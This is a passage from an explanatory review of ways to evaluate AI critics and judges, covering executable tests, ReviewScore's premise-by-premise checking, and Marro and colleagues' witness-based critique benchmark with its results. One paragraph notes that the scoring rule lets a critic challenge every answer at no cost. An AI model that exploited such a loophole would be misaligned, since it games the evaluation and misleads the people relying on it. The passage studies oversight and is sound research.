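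Running code can settle some disputes without relying on a judge's opinion. In one review from the *Nature* study, an AI critic objected that a program for simulating molecules didn't guard against a certain kind of unstable matrix, and reported that a small test with such a matrix made the program's solver fail. A judge could confirm the failure by repeating the test, but that wouldn't show whether the problem ever arose in the paper's simulations. Tests can also be wrong, as with the hardware module that passed its simulation despite contradicting its specification.

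Another remedy is to break a criticism into smaller claims. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's ratings diverged when a criticism of a paper combined true and false premises, because they weighed the premises differently. The researchers had a model list every premise, including unstated ones, and used a logic program to check that the conclusion followed from them. Model judges agreed with people significantly better when they rated each premise separately, but overall agreement was still only moderate, with kappas of 0.3 to 0.4. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, one false premise makes the whole criticism count as misinformed, even if its main point is sound.

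### Requiring evidence with each critique

A judge that can't fully check a difficult piece of work may still be able to check one specific objection. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) rely on this in the benchmark they present in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. A critique counts only if it includes a witness, which is evidence of an error that a judge can verify from a short excerpt. A counterexample, a failing test or an incorrect line of algebra would qualify. In the razor problem, a critic could cite the line that charges for both packs and the offer that makes one of them free.

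The judge has a limited budget and can uphold the critique, reject it or leave it unresolved. Under the rules, the judge must reject a critique, which then earns nothing, if the flaw is very minor or if the answer is wrong for a reason other than the one given.

To test the method, Marro and colleagues had eight models write questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answer one another's questions and challenge the answers. The two sides could debate each challenge, and then a panel of the other models ruled on it. People settled the cases where the panel wasn't unanimous. The models challenged about 620 of 1,819 answers. The panel upheld 566 of the challenges and rejected 10, and people settled the other 44.

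The high success rate could mean that the challenges were sound or that the panel was too agreeable. In a separate check that treated GPT-5.4's judgments as correct, agreement with the models' critiques ranged from 88% to 96%. But GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the panel, and people mostly judged disputed cases.

Marro and colleagues also found that even the rulings of GPT-3.5, a far weaker model, usually matched the human ones, which gives some support to the idea that a judge can be less capable than the critic. They add that the rankings hardly changed when models replaced the people, but this is weak evidence because people had decided so few of the roughly 1,900 results.

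The scoring rule does little to discourage false criticism. If a critic's challenge fails, the answerer wins, just as if the critic had accepted the answer. A critic therefore loses nothing by challenging every answer. The judge also upholds a critique that identifies a real error but also alleges a false one. To measure false criticism, a benchmark would need a separate ruling on each claim and a penalty for each rejected one.

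The method also misses some flaws. Among pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had refuted, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits mathematics and programming better than subjective work. A flag without a witness isn't necessarily false, so a benchmark should record it as unproven. Even a good witness may not show whether a flaw matters. In the paper on synthesizing musical sounds, a judge could quickly confirm that the experimenters hadn't repeated their runs, but deciding whether this undermined their conclusion would take expertise.
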